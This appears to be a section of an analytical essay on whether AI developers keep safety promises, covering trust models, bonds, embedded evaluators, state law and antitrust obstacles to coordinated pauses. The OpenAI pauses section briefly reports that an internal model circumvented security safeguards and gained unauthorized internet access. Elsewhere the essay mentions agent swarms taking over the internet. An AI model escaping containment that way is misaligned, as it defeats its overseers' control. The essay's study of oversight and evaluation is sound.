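Suppose that by openly withdrawing a promise a developer loses a share *s* of the trust it would lose through an exposed breach. In the running example, all later trust is worth 9, so the developer does better by keeping the promise only if

*g* ≤ 9*s*.

If *s* is a third, the promise holds against a temptation of up to 3. An exposed breach would be worthwhile only if the temptation were above 9, but a developer need not risk one if it would lose less by withdrawing. A judge should therefore ask what the developer would lose by changing its policy next month, as well as what it would lose if someone caught it cheating.

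Anthropic's *s* is difficult to estimate. Mowshowitz reports that most mainstream coverage described the change as the company abandoning or walking back its main safety promises. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company later in 2026. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

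However, Nolan links much of this anger to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The protesters wanted to ban it, and some of the researchers thought Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to it. The withdrawal may have made these critics less willing to accept the company's assurances, but it was not their only complaint.

Investors, meanwhile, put $81 billion into Anthropic's November share sale, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The company might have raised even more if it had kept the promise, but after such a sale it is hard to believe that investors lost much trust in it. If a fifth of Anthropic's trust came from people who cared about the promise, and half of that was lost, *s* would be 0.1. The promise would then have failed against any temptation above 0.9, and the temptation in the running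 example is higher than that.

### Other companies weaken their promises

Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one. Williams and Freund worried that some of them would use Anthropic's withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without matching its promise to publish more about its risks.

By July 2026 the weakening had spread beyond Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first, with a C+, and OpenAI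 and Google DeepMind each received a C.

Axios notes that several reviewers had strong concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long called for aggressive action, so the reviewers were not a neutral sample of experts. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, which left reviewers with less information about them. Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, objected that the method penalized developers that release their model weights. These problems could affect the grades, but they matter less to the finding about pause commitments, which readers can check against the companies' published policies.

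The timing fits the reputational account. When the danger thresholds were still remote, all four companies promised to pause, and they weakened those promises as their models became more capable. The timing doesn't show that any company hid a breach, or that the others copied Anthropic, since they faced similar pressures and could have acted for the same reasons.

When several companies weaken their promises together, each has less trust to lose. According to the reviewers, an engineer who leaves Anthropic because it dropped its pause commitment will not find a firmer one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the share of trust lost by withdrawing falls from a third to a ninth, the largest temptation the promise can withstand falls from 3 to 1. A judge assessing one developer's promise should therefore also check whether its rivals still make similar ones.

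The index may still create some pressure in the other direction. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown little interest in the early surveys but more than half took part in this one, which he took as a sign that they cared. A company can care about its grade for reputational reasons alone, so their participation is weak evidence of disposition.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

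In early 2026, according to the Keen On podcast episode *Is Anthropic Wrong?*, Amodei refused to let the Department of War use Anthropic's best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported him while negotiating a separate deal with the administration. The refusal seemed likely to cost Anthropic business in one of the ways that Step 4 described, because a rival was ready to take the work.

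The dispute soon reached a federal court. Dubach, a blogger who writes about the company's finances, mentions an injunction in March 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic and five other companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, so the refusal had not permanently shut Anthropic out of dealings with the government.

Consumers seem to have rewarded the company. Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman* (2026) reported that removals of OpenAI's ChatGPT app rose 295% and that Anthropic's app climbed to second place in the App Store. The percentage doesn't show how many people switched, and many may have switched back. But customers can react to a developer's conduct on surveillance and weapons, even if they would not mind a broken promise to pause.

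Reputation can explain the refusal if Anthropic expected this reaction or wanted to keep employees who would have objected to the contract, and disposition can explain it if the company's leaders would have refused anyway. To tell the two apart, a judge would need to know what the leaders expected when they refused, not what happened afterwards. If they expected to lose a large customer and gain nothing, the refusal is strong evidence that they acted on some principle.

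Even then, it might not be evidence of a disposition to keep promises. A company can refuse work it considers wrong and still drop an old commitment it considers mistaken. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for the refusal but has more hope for stands a company takes immediately than for promises to take one later. When a company refuses today, others don't have to predict what its leaders will want later.

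Keith Teare, a guest on Keen On, thought Amodei had blundered by trying to set government policy through a sales contract. On that view, even a sincere refusal may be a mistake. Someone judging whether a developer will keep its commitments can leave that question open, since a principle can make conduct predictable whether or not it is wise. How long the principle will last is less certain. Dubach thinks Amodei showed that his concern for safety was real when he refused an offer to lead OpenAI in November 2023, but adds that three years of roughly tenfold revenue growth have made Anthropic a different company.

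### OpenAI's pauses and the September statements

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August, as Axios reported at the time, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Between 20 September and 1 October, it paused more of its work, including both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lotz reports that an internal model had circumvented security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

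Neither reputation nor disposition is needed to explain a pause like this. A company that can't contain its own model may damage its computers, expose itself to lawsuits or lose control of valuable research. Under Step 1's condition, a developer gains by going ahead. If going ahead with faulty containment would do OpenAI more harm than good, it has a reason to stop even if nobody is watching and it has promised nothing. The pause was still costly, but it shows only that OpenAI would stop for about 12 days after a serious failure in its own systems.

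Between the two pauses, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported a slower pace. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported on 12 September Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

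These statements are easy to make. A company that wants everyone to slow down has reason to make one, and so does a company that wants only its rivals to slow down. As in Binmore's stag hunt (Step 1), a listener cannot tell from the words which kind of company is speaking. None of the speakers said they would slow down alone, so any of them could continue at full speed without breaking a promise.

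The White House accord of 29 September gave sceptics another reason for doubt, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed (Step 4). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic and OpenAI signed it 17 days after their chief executives had called for a slowdown.

Other people worried that the companies might slow down. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Step 2 suggested that customers might not punish a developer for breaking a promise to pause, but these customers went further and tried to punish developers for supporting restraint at all. If many customers felt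 this way, developers who wanted a good reputation with them would have a reason to race.

### The November delay

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the six-week delay he announced on 30 November. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and other safety work, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

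Moving staff may be better evidence than the delay. Outsiders don't know whether pretraining was ready to begin in November, and a company can make up some lost time by training faster later. Moving experienced people away from building models is harder to fake, since colleagues and recruits can see where they work. Nolan reports that the earlier group moved indefinitely. Williams and Freund had suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, but the company has not promised to keep the people it moved in their new roles.

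Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay did not affect Anthropic's current models, so the company could keep earning money from them. The newly raised $81 billion also made a short delay easier to afford. But a newly listed company has shareholders who may object if a rival overtakes it.

Shareholders did not seem to object that day. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, and Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) later put the gain at 12%. Investors might have valued the company's caution, or thought the delay would cost little. They may also have been reacting to rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December the company confirmed it had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

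Rivals had responded with proposals by early December. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no matching delay. If Anthropic hoped its example would slow the race, the test is whether its rivals train more slowly, which outsiders will need longer to find out.

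Amodei's "Race to the Top" gives a reputational reason to expect that developers might keep their commitments, because companies copy a rival's practices when they lose recruits over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that it can mislead companies. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. If the rivals discovered this, they would have less reason to keep copying Anthropic.

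Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to. Someone judging the company therefore can't treat its most impressive decisions as typical, particularly since it has more reason to publicize them than its other decisions.

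Some critics thought the delay was too short to reveal much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days, which is a much easier promise to keep.

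Both accounts fit the delay so far. A company with a disposition to be careful might have delayed, and so might a company that wanted to answer its critics and expected to lose little by doing so. If the chance of delaying was 90% for a company with the disposition and 80% for one without it, as in the popular promise at the start of this step, the delay would raise a judge's estimate that Anthropic has the disposition only from 23% to 25%. Anthropic would then have to do something twice as likely from a company with the disposition as from one without it to return the estimate to 40%, where it stood before the February withdrawal.

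Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay could provide such evidence. Suppose its safety progress falls short, a rival is about to take the lead and investors want training to begin. A company concerned only with its reputation would extend the delay if it expected the trust it gained to outweigh the harm of falling behind, while a company disposed to hold back would extend it even if it expected a net loss. Outsiders can tell whether Anthropic has met its condition only if it explains what progress it requires or lets someone independent judge its progress.

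After the policy change in February, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week delay during which the company's shares rose would be a weak case for that admission, but a longer delay that lost Anthropic its lead would be a much stronger one.

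## Step 9: Add bonds, inspection or law where reputation falls short

A developer may still keep a promise that reputation alone cannot support if it has something else to lose. In a race like the one in Step 4, suppose the prize is 100 and a breach has a 10% chance of putting the developer beyond punishment. By breaking its promise, the developer gains 1 immediately, plus a chance at the prize worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 today. The total is 10, but its later dealings are worth only 9, so reputation falls short by 1.

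### Bonds

The developer could deposit money with a bank and agree to forfeit it by breaking the promise. If it would lose the money at once, a bond of *B* is large enough when

δ/(1 − δ) + *B* ≥ *g* + δ*wW*.

Here *B* has to be 1, which is $2 billion if trust is worth $2 billion a year. Suppose the bank takes the money a year later, and only if the developer has not escaped. The delay cuts the bond to 0.9 of its face value, and the bank has a 90% chance of collecting, so 0.81*B* must be at least 1. The bond then has to be about 1.24, or $2.5 billion.

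Both figures assume that everyone sees the breach. If only half of breaches are detected, the developer may break the promise and still keep its later dealings, and the promise falls short by about 5. The developer would also lose the bond only half the time, so the bond has to be about 10, or $20 billion. A bond therefore works best alongside inspection.

An honest developer gets its bond back and loses only the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If a $2 billion bond earns 4% a year and the company could have earned 10%, the bond costs it $120 million a year. A developer that expected to be caught cheating would expect to lose the whole $2 billion. Posting a bond is therefore better evidence of a developer's intentions than an assurance, which both kinds of developer would give (Step 1).

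Somebody has to decide whether the developer has broken its promise, which is easier if the promise names a date (Step 2). Whoever receives the forfeited money has a motive to allege a breach, so they should have no part in that decision.

A developer that wins the race by breaking its commitment still loses the money it posted as a bond if the bond is forfeited at once, but not if the bond has to be collected later. Once the developer has won, neither kind of bond gives it a reason to keep its next promise, because it would not need to post another.

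### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspection raises *q*, the chance that a breach becomes known. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

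Evaluators' right to publish what they find matters almost as much as their access. Suppose outsiders would otherwise discover 5% of breaches, which deters a temptation of up to 0.45. If evaluators independently catch 40% of breaches and can tell the public, *q* rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.43, and the limit rises to 3.9. If they can publish only half of what they catch, *q* is 0.24 and the limit is 2.2.

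Access during training also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late for dangers that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. Such tests would also come too late to catch a developer breaking a promise to delay training, which it could do months before it had a model to release.

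Anthropic acted first, announcing on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

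OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR's first assessment focuses on one large training run.

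Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

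The rules on publication are a compromise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know there was a gap, much as METR's readers knew about Anthropic's redactions (Step 2).

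Those limits were already an issue by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

The pilot is also a small test of whether OpenAI keeps its word. Mowshowitz is glad that the company chose credible assessors without being forced to, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention the September pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it commits companies to working with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems work as their designers intended.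 Altman set no date, so OpenAI can still keep his promise. But the four assessments mostly concern how models behave. An outsider checking whether the company was keeping a promise to pause would learn little from a study of one training run if a second were taking place elsewhere.

The evaluator's independence is a separate problem. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson 2026) reports that sceptics in the industry see METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as disqualifying it from evaluating Anthropic's competitors. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and SE Gyges argues that it would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. These ties matter most for a joint pause, because every company in it has to believe the same evaluator.

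Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would address part of this problem. The Decoder reports that the rules would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. Evaluators could still have friends at the companies they evaluate, which may be hard to avoid in such a small field.

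In the race at the start of this step, the promise fails even if everyone sees the breach, so raising *q* does not help. Evaluators could still help by raising the alarm early enough for others to respond, which lowers the chance of escape. The promise holds once that chance falls from 10% to just under 8.9%. Once a developer had won, it could end the evaluators' access, and they could announce this, but nobody could punish it by then.

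### Smaller promises

Two developers can also divide one large promise into several small ones. Suppose they agree to pause for a year, and a developer that secretly trains throughout gains 12 while its partner loses 12. Later dealings are worth only 9 to the developer, so the promise fails. If they agree to pause for three months at a time, and each checks on the other before continuing, a developer that cheats might gain only 3 and its partner might lose only 3. The gain is then less than the value of later dealings, so the promise holds.

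Each party also needs less trust to begin. If kept promises are still worth 10 in total, the reasoning in Step 1 implies that pausing for three months is worthwhile when the partner is at least one-third likely to keep its word. No amount of trust would be enough to justify the year-long promise.

Developers gain little by dividing a year into three-month pauses if they can't detect a breach within three months. Australia waited almost that long, 83 days, to hear about the Medicare intrusion (Step 2).

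Lotz reports that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period (Step 8) will apply to each model that "advances the frontier", so it has this form. Anthropic gives up little with each wait and must keep the promise again for every such model, so outsiders could build up a record of whether it does, instead of waiting years for one decisive test. They would need an evaluator's help, because they can't see how the company uses its models internally.

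Splitting a large promise into smaller ones doesn't always reduce the temptation to cheat. In a race that accelerates, three months of secret training near the end could be worth more than all the earlier quarters combined. A developer might then keep every earlier promise just to reach the last step, where almost the whole prize could be at stake. Once it had won, it would have no more reason to keep the next small promise than a large one.

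### Sharing the prize

Developers can reduce the temptation to win alone by agreeing to share the gains. If the prize is 100, a developer that must give away a little over 11% of it no longer gains by breaking its promise. Sharing also leaves the loser better off, so each developer has less reason to fear a rival's breach.

The next table shows how much of each device the promise needs if the developer relies on that device alone and every breach is discovered. For the bonds and the sharing, the escape probability is set at 10%.

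| Prize (*W*) | Bond lost at once | Bond collected a year later, if the developer has not escaped | Escape probability that inspection must achieve | Share of the prize to give away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.24 | 8.9% | 11% |
| 300 | 19 | 23.5 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 82 | 101 | 0.9% | 91% |

For a prize of 1,000, the immediate bond would be $164 billion, about twice what Anthropic raised in its record share sale. Combining devices reduces the bond needed in the middle row. If inspection halves the escape probability to 5% and the developer agrees to give away 30% of the prize, a bond of 1.45, or $2.9 billion, is enough.

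But the calculation for sharing assumes that the winner pays. If a developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone could make it pay, it has to promise 22% of a prize of 100 to reduce the temptation by the same amount. If it expects to escape all enforcement, its promise to share has the same weakness as the windfall clause in Step 3 and doesn't reduce the temptation at all.

Transferring shares before the race ends is safer, because a rival that already owned 12% of a developer would not depend on the winner to hand over the shares. But ownership is a legal right, so it has value after a win only if the winner still obeys courts or needs investors. Rivals that bought stakes in one another would also attract attention from competition authorities.

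### What state law makes enforceable

Law can replace the fear of lost trust with a court-imposed penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that secretly skips a test it promised in its framework therefore breaks the law.

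New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

These fines are tiny compared with the temptations in a race. If trust is worth $2 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals 0.0005 years of trust, and California would have to prove 2,000 violations at the maximum penalty to close a gap of one year. The laws probably help more by making breaches easier to discover. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A judgment against a developer would also give its partners a public record, like the one the merchant judge in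 Step 2 had to create for traders.

Neither law stops a developer from changing its framework. Under California's SB 53, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore restricts secret breaches much more than open withdrawals like Anthropic's in February 2026. A developer can also write vague commitments into its framework, or put its most demanding ones in a separate voluntary document. An outsider should check which document contains a promise before assuming that a court could enforce it.

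In his second essay, Amodei outlines federal legislation that would go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and by limiting the speed of AI development. Under such a law, a company could not simply dismiss an evaluator whose report it disliked. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Why rivals can't simply sign a contract

A binding contract between developers to pause together could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, 2026), Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as this kind of agreement.

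Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
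|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court might condemn it *per se* |

The features that would make a pause credible also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for breaking the deal. A bond that one rival forfeits to another would be one such consequence. A developer should face less legal risk if it posts a bond on its own initiative, for a promise that doesn't depend on any understanding with its rivals.

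Developers could not count on safety as a defence even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents catastrophe, but a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that fear of a case can deter cooperation even when that fear has little legal basis.

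The suspicion is reasonable. Olson reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that leading companies could use a slowdown to preserve their lead. Customers would then have fewer new products, and smaller rivals might never catch up. Outsiders can have trouble telling an honest pause from a cartel, as they do with honest and dishonest promises.

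Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Associated Press reported that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The two may have had different work in mind. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone else's agreement, but Felstead considers a joint limit on speed the most dangerous case.

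The chatbot subscribers sued over the companies' slowdown statements (Step 8) six days after Amodei's essay. According to Felstead's analysis, they will have difficulty showing an agreement, since companies may reach the same view separately. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit shows that developers can face legal costs before they have signed anything. It also shows that a waiver would give limited protection if federal agencies only promised not to prosecute, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

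These costs weaken a joint promise just as a fall in the value of trust would. If each developer expects litigation to cost it 0.3 every year it cooperates, a year of kept promises is worth 0.7 instead of 1, and all later years together are worth 6.3 instead of 9. Legal risk also gives a respectable excuse to a developer that wants to leave a pause, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its lawyers had really insisted on leaving.

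Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause. It would be cleaner for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Under such a law, developers would also not have to trust each other's promises, though they would still need to be inspected.

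A statute is the most likely of these devices to bind a developer that has already won, as long as the government is still able and willing to cut off its electricity and chips (Step 4). Congress could make that confrontation less likely by setting the thresholds low enough that developers have to stop while others can still punish them.
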